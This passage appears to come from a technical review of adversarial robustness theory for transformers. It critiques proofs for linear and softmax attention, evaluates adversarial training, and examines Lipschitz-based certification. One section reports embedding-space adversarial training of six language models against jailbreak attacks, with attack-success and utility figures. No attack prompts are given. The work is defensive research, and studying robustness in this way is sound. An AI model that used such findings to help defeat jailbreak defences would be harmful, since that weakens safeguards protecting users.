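Training also changes E, and the theorem doesn't specify how. Doubling ε and all the singular values leaves the fraction in the bound unchanged. So if training with larger perturbations also enlarged the embeddings, which would make the perturbations relatively smaller, the bound might not fall.

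Fu and Wang's experiments use ε = 0.05, whose fourth power is about 0.000006. This hardly affects the denominator unless the smallest singular value is around 0.05 or less. If it is larger, the bound predicts almost no benefit from the training, although the measured benefit is large.

The fraction can be much smaller when the singular values are equal. If ε is 1, it is about 16 for singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5, but 1.5 if all three are 1. To improve the method, Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the variance of the singular values to the training loss. They tested this on six language models against six jailbreak attacks. In the table, utility is the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for length. Attack success is the mean over the six attacks, calculated from their results.

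| Model | Utility: original → embedding training → with penalty | Attack success: original → embedding training → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 → 36.7 → 65.1 | 60.1 → 7.6 → 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 → 15.8 → 29.1 | 59.8 → 4.9 → 5.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 → 67.5 → 65.8 | 21.2 → 12.4 → 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 → 45.7 → 29.7 | 20.5 → 2.1 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 → 77.1 → 74.1 | 53.8 → 12.5 → 9.0 |
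| Gemma-2B | 64.0 → 41.8 → 40.4 | 21.7 → 6.1 → 6.3 |

Embedding training clearly works against these attacks and is quick, taking about 13 to 16 minutes for each of the larger models. But it greatly reduces utility, which fell from 91 to 16 for Mistral.

The penalty made Vicuna and Mistral much more useful but slightly easier to attack. Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 became harder to attack but lost two or three points of utility. Llama-3.1 lost 16 points of utility without becoming more robust on average, and Gemma did slightly worse on both measures. Fu and Wang conclude that the penalty gives a better trade-off between robustness and utility, but they discuss the results for only the first four of these models.

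Even the gains may not come from the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in ordinary embedding training but only 0.1 when they added the penalty. Putting less weight on resisting attacks could by itself make a model more useful and easier to attack, which is what happened to Vicuna and Mistral. Varying the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 produced no clear trend in utility or robustness. Fu and Wang suggest that their optimiser, AdamW, cancels much of the effect by rescaling the gradients. They don't report a run with the weight at 0.1 and no penalty, which would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the lower weight.

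## Why these proofs fail for softmax attention, and what must replace them

The theorems about attacked queries depend on linear attention at four steps, which are easiest to see in Kumano's proof:

1. The prediction for a query x is w·x, where w depends only on the demonstrations. The worst perturbation of size ε therefore lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖.
2. In a long prompt, averages over the demonstrations approach a few low-order moments of the data. For Gaussian clusters these are the mean μ and the matrix Σ + μμᵀ, and w is a function of them.
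3. The adversarial loss is a convex function of w with a single minimum, so the proof can identify the weights that minimise it.
4. The worst-case margin of a random query has a normal distribution with a known mean and variance, which gives the robust error.

If the attacker alters the demonstrations, step 1 can fail even for linear attention. Shifting both a key and its value by δ turns their product kv into kv + (k + v)δ + δ², so the prediction is quadratic in the perturbation. Fu and Wang therefore need a surrogate loss.

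### A perturbation that the gradient misses

With softmax attention, step 1 fails for attacked queries too. Suppose a layer has three demonstrations with one-dimensional keys −1, 0 and 1 and values 1, 0 and 1, and the score of key k for a query x is 2xk. Then

softmax output = (exp(−2x) + exp(2x)) / (exp(−2x) + 1 + exp(2x))

At x = 0 the three weights are equal and the output is 2/3. Moving the query left or right raises the output equally, to about 0.88 at x = ±1, so the gradient at x = 0 is zero. If the model gives one label below 0.8 and another above it, an attacker can change the label by shifting the query by 0.66. The linear formula, with the gradient at x = 0 as the weight, would give zero loss of margin for any budget. Linear attention with the same scores and values outputs zero for every query, so analysing it would not reveal the problem.

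PGD would not move if it started exactly at x = 0, but a random starting point fixes that here. The linear formula is still unreliable after we add a curvature term, because the estimate becomes 2/3 + 4x²/9, which is 1.11 at x = 1, and the output can never exceed 1.

A proof needs a bound that holds over the whole budget. In this example the slope never exceeds 0.285, so a perturbation of size 1 can't raise the output above about 0.95. This bound is valid, though higher than the true maximum of 0.88.

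*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses this kind of argument to construct attention networks whose robustness is known in advance, as test cases for verification software. The proof first shows that the highest-scoring key for each position keeps its lead under every allowed perturbation. It then bounds how far the attention output can move, multiplies this by the Lipschitz constant of the rest of the network, and checks that the margin is large enough. A theorem about trained models could follow the same plan, but it would have to show that training produces weights with these properties, whereas the designer of a test case chooses the weights directly.

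| Step | Linear attention | Softmax attention | What a proof needs instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst perturbation | Exact formula | Depends on the query, and the gradient can miss it | A bound on the output's change over the whole budget |
| Averages over demonstrations | A few moments | Ratios of exponentials | An approximation that holds for every allowed query at once |
| Trained weights | Convex problem in w | Queries, keys and values interact | A description of the weights that adversarial training reaches |
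| Robust error | Normal distribution of margins | Unknown distribution | A bound on the probability of a small margin |

### Ratios of exponentials

Softmax attention divides one sum of exponentials by another, so its output depends on more than the mean and covariance of the demonstrations. Gaussian data are an exception when the prompt is very long. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett, 2026) gives the calculation. Multiplying a Gaussian density with mean zero and covariance Σ by exp(a·x) moves its mean to Σa and rescales it. The softmax denominator cancels the rescaling, so the attention-weighted average is Σa. This is linear in the query because a is the query times a fixed matrix. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) uses this to show that softmax and linear heads share the same predictor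 for infinitely long contexts.

Kumano's data form two Gaussian clusters, at μ and −μ. For these data, the same calculation shows that one softmax layer with unlimited demonstrations outputs tanh(a·μ) if the inputs are the keys and the labels are the values. Since tanh is increasing, the predicted label is the sign of a linear function of the query, and the worst perturbation again has a simple formula.

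This no longer holds with a second layer. Its values contain the tanh terms from the first layer, so its output is a nonlinear function of two different projections of the query, one along μ and one along Σμ. Kumano's construction relies on extra layers whenever the features that carry the signal have different variances, so the problem affects most of the cases his theorem covers.

Real prompts are also finite. Boursier and Boyer prove that the average squared gap between softmax attention and its infinite-prompt limit shrinks as the prompt grows, for a broad class of data that includes Gaussian inputs. But they average over random queries, while an attacker picks the worst one. Their proof also has to treat query vectors with large norms separately, because the approximation gets worse as the norm grows.

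By a rough calculation, if the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, softmax attention over N demonstrations is about as noisy as a plain average over N·exp(−s²) of them. For N = 1,000, that is about 370 demonstrations when s = 1 but only 18 when s = 2. Since s is proportional to the norm of the query vector, an attacker who can increase that norm can make the output depend on fewer demonstrations.

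The missing lemma would bound the gap for every query within the budget at once. A standard method is to lay a fine grid over the allowed queries, bound the gap at each grid point, and use a Lipschitz constant for the points in between. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension, so the method works only if a large gap at any single point is exponentially unlikely. A bound on the average squared gap is too weak to show this. Goel and colleagues prove exponential bounds for the gradient used in training by keeping the key-query matrix small, and their technique looks like the better starting point.

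### Training queries, keys and values together

*Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) names two obstacles to analysing how softmax attention trains. Each output depends on all the inputs through the softmax weights, and the loss is not convex. The analysis keeps the softmax but covers only one layer whose weights stay close to their random starting values.

Goel and colleagues go much further. They prove that a network with any number of softmax layers, all trained at once on finite data, approaches the lowest possible error. After t steps on n examples of dimension d, with high probability,

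excess error ≤ A·exp(−ct) + B·d⁴·log(n)/n

up to lower-order terms. Neither c nor B depends on the number of layers. The proof starts from the infinite-data limit, in which every layer is linear and training amounts to finding matrices whose products add up to a target matrix. With finite data each layer's output differs slightly from this limit, and the proof bounds the difference one layer after another.

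The theorem assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and that the label is a fixed linear function of the input plus noise, so the model doesn't have to infer a new task from its prompt. Each layer has one head, a single matrix in place of separate query and key projections, and no feed-forward network. The part of the target that the layers have to learn must be a symmetric positive definite matrix. The guarantee also requires a special optimiser, Hera-PSD, instead of the usual AdamW. In a forecasting experiment, the test error was 0.27 with Hera-PSD and 2.22 with AdamW, but a simpler variant with no guarantee reached 0.04.

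Adversarial training adds an attacker, so the perturbed examples change whenever the weights do. Kumano avoids this difficulty with a formula that gives the worst perturbation for any weights, which turns the nested problem into an ordinary minimisation. Softmax attention has no such formula, and its worst perturbation can jump as the weights change. In the three-key example, x = 1 and x = −1 are equally bad. If training makes one of the outer values slightly larger than the other, the worst query is on that side, and a later step can move it to the opposite side. Many convergence proofs assume that the gradient changes smoothly, and a jump like this violates that assumption.

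A replacement lemma would have to show that training still makes progress whichever perturbation the attacker chooses. Zhang and colleagues get part of the way for a small vision transformer by tracking the weights along fixed directions instead of following the attacker from step to step.

Besides proving convergence, we need to know what the trained layer does, and results from clean training differ on what that is. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), a single softmax layer learns to imitate one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. Its weights converge to finite values, and its attention remains a weighted average over all the demonstrations.

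*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) instead finds that training tends to concentrate attention on very few tokens. The paper tests this with a classification task in which each token alone determines the label, so a model could safely spread its attention. An attacker who changed one token could still easily reverse the predictions of a model with one layer and one head. The weakness gradually disappeared with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

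The tasks and training objectives differ, so both results can be right. But a layer that averages over 100 demonstrations and one that relies on a single token differ greatly in their robustness to altered tokens. A robustness theorem therefore has to establish which of these solutions training reaches on the given task.

### What the rest of the transformer adds

In masked linear attention, each layer multiplies the query by a matrix, so a ball of allowed queries becomes an ellipsoid, which is easy to describe. Softmax layers distort the ball in more complicated ways. In the three-key example, queries between −1 and 1 produce outputs between 0.67 and 0.88, and the clean output is at the bottom of that range. If we bound only the size of the change, at 0.22, our analysis of the next layer must cover every input from 0.45 to 0.88, which is twice the true range. If the same doubling happened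 at each of twelve layers, we would overstate the final range by a factor of 4,096.

A theorem about deep softmax models therefore needs a description of the possible outputs that stays accurate from layer to layer. Goel and colleagues use a similar layer-by-layer argument, but it covers clean Gaussian inputs and small attention scores, not inputs chosen by an attacker.

Because layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation σ, a proof needs a lower bound on σ. This is easy for a single layer, because a perturbation of Euclidean length ε can change σ by at most ε/√d, where d is the number of entries. With d = 512, σ = 1 and ε = 5, for example, σ stays above 0.77. In later layers, ε has to be the size of the perturbation when it reaches that layer, which depends on how much the earlier layers have amplified it.

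Feed-forward networks and residual connections complicate the analysis of training. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) analyses one layer that combines both with single-head softmax attention. Residual connections make training converge faster, probably because the attention output can otherwise lose rank, meaning its vectors become too similar. The analysis covers only clean training, but it shows that a convergence proof can include the parts that the robustness theorems leave out.

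### Tokens that an attacker adds

A bound for small changes to existing vectors does not apply to an attacker who inserts tokens. The lemma needed here would bound the effect of k new tokens. For a single softmax layer it is simple to derive. Suppose the prompt has N tokens and no score, old or new, is larger than B in absolute value. The new tokens together then receive a share of the attention of at most

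k / (k + N·exp(−2B))

The output moves by at most this share times the greatest distance between any two values. With 1,000 tokens and B = 2, one added token receives at most 5% of the attention, but with B = 4 the limit is 75%. Twenty added tokens can receive up to 52% even when B = 2. So the bound is useful only if the scores stay small, and trained models have no built-in limit on them. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) cites an earlier theoretical result that changing one token can sharply change the attention scores in attention with random features. In deeper layers, the added tokens also change the keys and values of all the other tokens, and the formula does not include this effect.

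Results on prompt length for linear attention do not reliably transfer to softmax attention. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained models on prompts of length 40 and tested them on other lengths. Linear attention failed on longer prompts, but softmax attention still worked because its denominator adjusts to the number of tokens. *In-context classification* (2026) warns that its theoretical conclusions about prompt length probably depend on the explicit averaging in linear attention.

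### Data without a clean split into signal and noise

The training theorems assume data in which the useful signal is easy to isolate, such as Kumano's Gaussian clusters. Zhang and colleagues put the signal in one patch of the image and make the noise in the other patches orthogonal to it, but the attacker's changes destroy this orthogonality, so the proof has to bound the resulting overlap. In a photograph, the same pixels can carry both signal and noise, and nobody has specified the distribution of photographs mathematically.

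Without a known distribution, step 4 has no formula for the robust error. Softmax may also change the distribution of outputs even when the data stay the same. In all four settings that *In-context classification* compares, the outputs of a trained softmax layer varied noticeably less than the linear theory predicted. This affects the robust error, which depends on the spread of the margins as well as their mean. In the earlier example with two Gaussian features, reducing the standard deviation of the margin from 0.5 to 0.4 would lower the robust error from 31% to 27%.

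Measurement could replace the assumption about the data. Suppose someone could prove, for a particular trained model, how much any allowed perturbation can lower the margin at each input. The robust error would then be at most the share of inputs whose clean margin is no larger than this amount. If that share were measured on a random sample of 10,000 new inputs, the true share would be at most about 1.2 percentage points higher, with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. This would avoid having to describe photographs or English text mathematically, though it would not explain why training produced a robust model.

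### Is linear attention an adequate proxy?

Since these gaps are hard to close, it matters whether we can learn enough about softmax models from theorems about linear attention. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) made the best-known argument that we might, in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*. They trained three-layer linear transformers on small regression tasks and found the main peculiarities that others had reported for full transformers. In both kinds of model, the Adam optimiser works much better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the gradient noise includes unusually large values.

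The loss surface is also more unevenly curved along SGD's path than along Adam's. The measured unevenness was 1.4 to 3.5 times as high for SGD as for Adam in full transformers, and 1.6 to 9.6 times as high in the linear models.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of model are similar to optimise, but weak evidence about robustness, because models that train in similar ways can respond differently to perturbed inputs. Ahn and colleagues claim only that the models are similar to optimise. They also note that linear attention may spread attention more widely than softmax attention does, and that linear attention does significantly better on linear regression.

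According to *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, two softmax heads can approximately reproduce one linear head by using opposite scores and subtracting their outputs, if the token embeddings average to zero. In the three-key example, negating the scores leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the difference is zero, which is also the output of linear attention. But a trained model need not use its heads this way, and on some tasks it would do worse if it did.

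*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies one such task, in which the answer depends on a single token at a random position and the model has to recognise which one. Softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error on this task but linear attention can't, and both the exponential and the normalisation contribute to the difference. For classification, *Softmax ≥ Linear* finds that softmax attention performs a more flexible form of gradient descent, with a step size that adapts to the prompt.

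*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) provides more direct evidence by testing models on prompts that contain outliers. The accuracy of three-layer linear transformers dropped sharply once more than half of the demonstrations had outliers, while softmax transformers of the same depth avoided the drop. Using the linear model as a proxy would underestimate softmax robustness here, but overestimate it in the three-key example, where the linear model's output never changes. The robustness of a linear model is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on that of a softmax model, which is consistent with Anwar and colleagues' linear attacks missing their targets in GPT-2-style models.

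Linear attention is most convincing as a proxy for softmax attention when prompts are long and inputs are Gaussian. Boursier and Boyer show that softmax attention trains almost as if it were linear in this setting, and in their regression experiments the gap between the two models' errors narrowed as prompts got longer. Extending this to robustness would require proving that the two models' outputs differ by at most some η for every query within the budget. Any query whose worst-case margin under the linear model exceeded η would then be safe for the softmax model too, and Kumano's formulas would apply after subtracting η from the margin.

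## Proofs about softmax attention under adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues track how the weights of a small softmax model change during adversarial training, rather than comparing softmax attention with a linear proxy. Their theorem is the closest result so far to a robustness guarantee for a trained softmax transformer, although parts of its proof are doubtful.

### One attention layer and one informative patch

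Each image in the theorem has M patches, each a d-dimensional vector. The first patch is the signal, which is μ₊ for one label and μ₋ for the other. These two fixed vectors are orthogonal and have the same length ‖μ‖. The other patches contain only Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, orthogonal to both signals. The attacker can move every patch by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

The model has one softmax attention layer followed by a fixed linear output. Its output is

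output = a₁(x₁·v) + a₂(x₂·v) + … + a_M(x_M·v)

where aⱼ is the average share of attention that patch j receives, and v combines the value matrix with the fixed output weights. The shares add up to one. Training changes the query and key matrices, which determine the shares, and the value matrix, which determines v. The architecture comes from Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, who analysed the same model under clean training.

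Besides the budget, the theorem depends on the product N·SNR², where N is the number of training images and SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d) is the ratio of the signal patch's length to that of a typical noise patch. Every training step adds a little of each training patch to v. The same two signal patches recur throughout the training set, so their contributions accumulate, while each noise patch occurs only once. The signal's effect therefore exceeds that of any single noise patch by a factor of about N‖μ‖²/(σ²d), which is N·SNR². If this factor is too small, the model can reach a low training loss by memorising noise, which doesn't help with new images.

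The theorem has two cases. Here κ is the target training loss, and d_h is the dimension of the query and key vectors.

| | Small budgets | Moderate budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | At most of order ‖μ‖/log d_h | Above that, but at most of order ‖μ‖ |
| Data needed | N·SNR² at least of order 1 | N·SNR² at least of order 1/κ |
| Attention after training | Concentrates on the signal patch | Stays nearly uniform |
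| Training steps | Of order 1/κ | M times as many |

In both cases, with probability at least 1 − 1/d, the robust training loss falls to κ and

clean error ≤ exp(−C(‖μ‖/σ)²)

robust error ≤ exp(−C((‖μ‖ − ε)/σ)²)

for an unspecified constant C. If the signal is ten times as long as σ and the budget is a tenth of ‖μ‖, the exponents are −100C and −81C, so the attack costs little. Zhang and colleagues call this outcome benign overfitting, because the model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data.

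### Small budgets: attention learns the signal

The proof tracks how the weights respond to a fixed set of perturbed patches. At first, every patch receives about 1/M of the attention, and the value matrix learns to respond to the signal. Once its response to the signal is at least 3M times its response to any noise patch, shifting attention towards the signal lowers the loss, so the signal's attention scores rise. This speeds up learning in the value matrix. At the end of this phase, the signal patch gives each noise patch at most about N/√d_h of its attention, up to logarithmic factors, which is small only if d_h is much larger than N².

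The budget contains a logarithm because of the size of the attention scores, which stay below about ½ log d_h during this phase. If the attacker lengthens the signal patch by a fraction ε/‖μ‖, its query and key both grow by that fraction, so their product changes by about 2ε/‖μ‖ times its size, or at most (ε/‖μ‖)·log d_h. For ε of order ‖μ‖/log d_h, this change is bounded, and so is the factor by which an attention weight changes. Zhang and colleagues bound the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight under attack by e/2, or about 1.36.

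An attacker could then remove at most 26% of the signal's contribution by redirecting attention. The attacker can also change the values directly, but this lowers the output by at most ε‖v‖ because the attention weights sum to one. Subtracting both effects from the clean margin gives the bound on robust error.

The proof is weakest where it calculates the change in the scores, because the calculation works for a perturbation along the signal, but an attacker can choose any direction. When the key matrix is still random, the most sensitive direction changes a score about √d times as much as the signal direction does. Under the theorem's conditions, √d is far larger than the logarithms that would have to offset it. The theorem requires the value matrix's starting weights to be small enough to cancel a factor of √d. It has no such requirement for the query and key matrices, and a later step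 in the proof works only if their starting weights are above a minimum size.

Adversarial training might make the model insensitive to these directions, but the proof doesn't show that it does. The proof therefore covers only attackers who don't exploit the random starting weights.

### Moderate budgets: attention does nothing

For larger budgets, the proof compares how much a single training step on clean data would change the signal's attention score with how much an attacker can change it. The training step's effect is tiny because the learning rate is small, and the attacker's is larger. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack cancels whatever attention learns, so the shares stay near 1/M.

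This doesn't follow, because the gains from training can accumulate over many steps while the attacker's effect doesn't. With a small enough learning rate, the same comparison holds for any budget above zero, including the small ones for which attention is supposed to learn. The experiments are better evidence that attention can fail in this way.

Even if the conclusion is right, we learn little about softmax from this half of the theorem. With uniform attention, the output is the average of the products xⱼ·v, which is a linear function of the image, and the worst attack lowers it by exactly ε‖v‖, as in the linear models.

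We can also work out how much attack such a model could withstand. The best v points along μ₊ − μ₋, and the signal patch then contributes ‖μ‖‖v‖/√2, divided by M because the other patches share the attention. The model can be robust only if

ε < ‖μ‖/(√2·M)

The limit is 0.35‖μ‖ for two patches and 0.044‖μ‖ for 16. A ViT-B/16 divides a 224-pixel image into 196 patches, for which the limit is less than 0.004‖μ‖. The theorem doesn't show this dependence because it treats M as a constant, and the last step of the error proof drops a factor of M.

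### The largest budget that any model can resist

Zhang and colleagues also prove that every classifier has a robust error of at least one quarter once ε reaches ‖μ‖, because the attacker can then erase the signal by moving the first patch to zero.

A smaller perturbation does more damage. The two signals are √2‖μ‖ apart, so an attacker can move either one to their midpoint with a budget of ‖μ‖/√2, or about 0.71‖μ‖. The noise has the same distribution for both labels, so the attacked images contain no information about the label, and any classifier is wrong at least half the time.

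*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) uses the same kind of attack to identify the best robust classifier for Gaussian clusters.

In this setting, the robust Bayes error is zero when the perturbation radius is below ‖μ‖/√2 (about 0.71‖μ‖), and this limit is exact. The signal patch has no noise of its own, so below this limit a classifier that checks whether the first patch is closer to μ₊ or μ₋ is always right.

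The positive result allows budgets "of order ‖μ‖" without giving the constant, which must be less than 0.71. At ε = 0.8‖μ‖, the stated bound on robust error would approach zero as ‖μ‖/σ grows, but the true error can't be less than one half. The appendix analyses the moderate case at budgets approaching ‖μ‖, where no classifier can do better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues describe their range of budgets as almost tight, which is true only if one ignores constants. For uniform attention, the constant also shrinks as the number of patches grows.

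### How far the setting is from a real vision transformer

The theorem applies only in extremely high dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it requires d_h to be at least N²/κ², or more if SNR is far from one, and d to be at least N²d_h/κ². For N = 22 training images, a target loss of κ = 0.01 and SNR = 1, d_h must be about 5 million and d about 23 trillion. The main synthetic experiment used d_h = 128 and d = 1,024.

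The training procedure in the theorem finds the exact worst perturbation at every step, whereas the experiments approximate it with PGD. The model has no layer normalisation or residual connections, and the data have a clean split between signal and noise that photographs lack. Zhang and colleagues treat the feed-forward network as part of the value matrix, which works only if the network is linear. They argue that the result extends to any fixed number of attention heads.

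Budgets in other norms need a conversion. For p ≥ 2,

‖x‖_p ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2−1/p)·‖x‖_p

The paper's main text has the first of these inequalities backwards, but the appendix states the ℓ∞ case correctly. For ℓ∞ the factor is √d, because an attacker who can change each of d coordinates by ε can move the patch by a Euclidean distance of ε√d. So a guarantee for Euclidean budgets up to some limit covers ℓ∞ budgets only up to that limit divided by √d.

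A colour patch of 16 × 16 pixels has 768 values, so √d is about 28, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 becomes a Euclidean budget of 0.87 per patch. Suppose that each label's signal is a single value of 1, in a different place for each label. An ℓ∞ attacker needs a budget of 0.5 to make two labels' signals identical. A Euclidean attacker needs about 0.71, so a Euclidean guarantee converts to an ℓ∞ budget of at most about 0.026. The conversion is valid, but it misses most of the ℓ∞ robustness when the signal is concentrated in a few pixels.

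### Experiments on synthetic data and images

To test the condition on N·SNR², Zhang and colleagues trained models on 2 to 22 synthetic images of 16 patches, with SNR from 0.16 to 16 and ε = 0.05‖μ‖. They stopped each run when the training loss fell below 0.01. Clean and robust accuracy on 100 new images both changed from low to high across a boundary of the predicted form, N·SNR² = constant. With too little data or too much noise, the models fitted their training images but did not become reliably more robust.

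The budget in this experiment is slightly above 0.044‖μ‖, the limit for uniform attention over 16 patches. A model with uniform attention takes a linear average of the patches, and PGD easily finds the worst attack on a linear model. The models with high robust accuracy must therefore have learned to attend to the signal.

One step of the proof requires N·SNR² to be at least 60M² times an unspecified constant. With M = 16 patches, 60M² is 15,360, but the largest value of N·SNR² in the experiment was 5,632. Unless the constant is small, the proof covers none of these models, including those that did well.

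A second experiment tested the regimes using two patches, 25 training images and d_h = 512. At ε = 0.02‖μ‖, attention concentrated on the signal patch and the training loss quickly approached zero. At 0.1‖μ‖, the loss approached zero more slowly. Attention stayed nearly uniform and the value matrix grew much more, as the theorem predicts for moderate budgets.

The training loss didn't fall at a perturbation budget of 0.5‖μ‖. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their impossibility theorem, but that theorem applies only to budgets of at least ‖μ‖, and even the midpoint attack needs 0.71‖μ‖. A robust classifier therefore exists at 0.5‖μ‖, but training didn't find it. The limit for uniform attention, which is 0.35‖μ‖ with two patches, is a more likely explanation.

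Testing three budgets at one value of d_h can't establish whether the boundary between the regimes scales as ‖μ‖/log d_h. At d_h = 512 this expression equals 0.16‖μ‖, and attention failed at a smaller budget. The theorem allows this only because it leaves the constant unspecified. A direct test would have to vary d_h over an enormous range, because halving the predicted boundary requires raising d_h from 512 to 262,144.

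For the image experiments, Zhang and colleagues scaled each picture from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet to a Euclidean length of 5 and added Gaussian noise to set the SNR. With APGD, a stronger version of PGD, the attack budget was 5% of the signal's length for MNIST, 1% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for Tiny ImageNet. They trained a small transformer with two attention layers. In a separate test with five-step PGD, they trained only the last layer's query, key and value matrices in a pretrained ViT-Base. Clean and robust accuracy rose with both N and SNR on every dataset. Combining ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy, but clean and robust accuracy still rose with N and SNR.

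These results support the theorem less strongly than the synthetic ones do. Almost any classifier improves with more data and less noise, so the trend would probably have appeared even if the theorem were wrong.

### Bounding the gap between training and test

Other theorems bound how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, without analyzing the training process. In *Impact of Positional Encoding*, He and Xing (2025) prove such a bound for one layer of softmax attention under attack. Their model learns linear regression from t demonstrations in its prompt. The attacker may shift the inputs of the demonstrations and the query, but not the labels, by a total Euclidean distance of at most ε across the prompt.

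The main tool is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. For n training inputs, *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2023) defines it as

Rad = average over random signs s₁, …, sₙ of [ max over models h of (s₁h(x₁) + … + sₙh(xₙ))/n ]

A class containing a single model has complexity zero, because random signs cancel on average. A class that can match every pattern of signs with outputs of ±1 has complexity one. If no loss exceeds c, then with probability 1 − p, every model in the class satisfies

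test loss − training loss ≤ 2·Rad + 4c·√(2·log(4/p)/n)

where Rad is now the complexity of the models' losses. The adversarial version replaces each loss by the worst loss within the budget, so it bounds the gap between robust training loss and robust test loss. It holds for any training method, including adversarial training.

Without positional encoding (vectors added to the embeddings to mark each token's place in the sequence), He and Xing's bound on the adversarial complexity is, up to constants and a logarithmic factor,

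√(D/(n·t)) · Φ, where Φ = 1/(1 − √(d/t) − ε/√t)

D is the number of parameters that affect attention. The factor Φ arises because the t demonstrations have to determine a d-dimensional weight vector. In the direction they determine least well, the strength of the evidence is about √t − √d, and an attack with budget ε can reduce it by up to ε. The bound therefore fails once ε reaches √t − √d, which is about 4.1 for 40 demonstrations in five dimensions. In that case, a budget of 0.3 raises Φ by only 8%, though another constant in the bound also grows with ε.

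Trained positional encodings add a term proportional to √d/√n to the upper bound on the gap, and under attack they add another proportional to ε/√n. Neither term shrinks as the prompt gets longer. A larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger gap, let alone a larger robust error, so this result doesn't establish He and Xing's conclusion that positional encoding makes transformers more vulnerable.

The derivation also assumes that any two different parameter settings produce effective weight vectors that differ by a proportionate amount. This can't hold for the models in He and Xing's experiments, where about a million parameters determine a weight vector with five entries, so many different settings must produce the same vector. Their justification shows that the parameters can move the weight vector in every direction, which is a different property. The bound shrinks with t only because of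 this assumption, so that part of the result remains unproved.

Even if we accept the bound, it is probably too loose to be informative. With 309 training prompts, as in the experiments, and 40 demonstrations, √(D/(n·t)) is about 9, whereas a model that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 1 on clean prompts. The bound is therefore useful only if the omitted constants are small. The second term of the general inequality is also large, at 0.67c for 95% confidence, and a simpler model wouldn't reduce it.

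In simulations, He and Xing trained models on one fixed prompt from each of 309 tasks and tested them on 9,991 new tasks, using 40-step PGD attacks. The gap was larger with trained positional encodings at every prompt length, and it generally grew with the attack budget and shrank with the number of demonstrations. Rotary encoding, which has no trained parameters, gave about the same gap as no encoding. However, He and Xing started the trained encodings at 25 times their usual size to match the other embeddings, which may have enlarged the effect of the trained encodings.

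*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) gives such bounds for multi-layer transformers on clean data, with an excess error that shrinks like 1/n. He and Xing leave extending their own analysis to several layers for future work.

A small gap doesn't imply robustness, since even a model that always predicts zero has almost no gap. Kumano instead compares a trained model's robust error with the best possible robust error.

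A bound on robust test loss requires both an upper bound on robust training loss and a bound on the gap between the two. PGD can't supply the upper bound on training loss. That requires proving a bound on the worst loss for each training example, which for softmax attention means bounding how much the layer can amplify a perturbation.

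## Bounds on how much softmax attention amplifies a perturbation

A Lipschitz constant limits this amplification for every input at once. The margin rule given earlier used a separate constant for each class score. If the whole vector of scores has constant L in the Euclidean norm, a perturbation of length ε shrinks the margin by at most √2·Lε, because the worst move lowers the correct class's score and raises a rival's by the same amount. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) uses this to certify a prediction, which can't change as long as ε is smaller than

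certified radius = margin / (√2·L)

With a margin of 3 and L = 2, the radius is 1.06. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a large margin does not guarantee a large radius unless L is known to be small. A network with a margin of 30 and L = 1,000 has a certified radius of 0.02, while one with a margin of 1 and L = 1 has a radius of 0.71.

### Softmax is tame, but attention is not

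Softmax by itself shrinks perturbations. Let p₁ to pₙ be the attention weights. Raising score i changes weight i at a rate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and every other weight j at a rate of −pᵢpⱼ. If an attacker may move every score by up to ε, weight i rises fastest when its own score goes up and all the others go down. The rate is then 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/2, so softmax has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2 in the ℓ∞ norm. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves the same for every ℓp norm and shows that no smaller constant works. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1, and one had reported 1/4.

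If two tokens have equal scores, raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes their weights from 0.50 each to about 0.55 and 0.45. Each weight moves about half as far as its score, which is close to the limit.

The difficulty comes from the scores, which are products of two vectors that both depend on the input. Suppose a query x attends to two tokens, a and −a, which serve as both keys and values. The scores are ax and −ax, and

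output = a·(exp(ax) − exp(−ax)) / (exp(ax) + exp(−ax)) = a·tanh(ax)

The slope of this function at x = 0 is a². With a = 1, moving the query from 0 to 0.1 moves the output by about 0.1. With a = 10, the same step moves the output by about 7.6, and with a = 100, by almost exactly 100. Since a can be as large as we like, no single constant bounds the amplification for all inputs.

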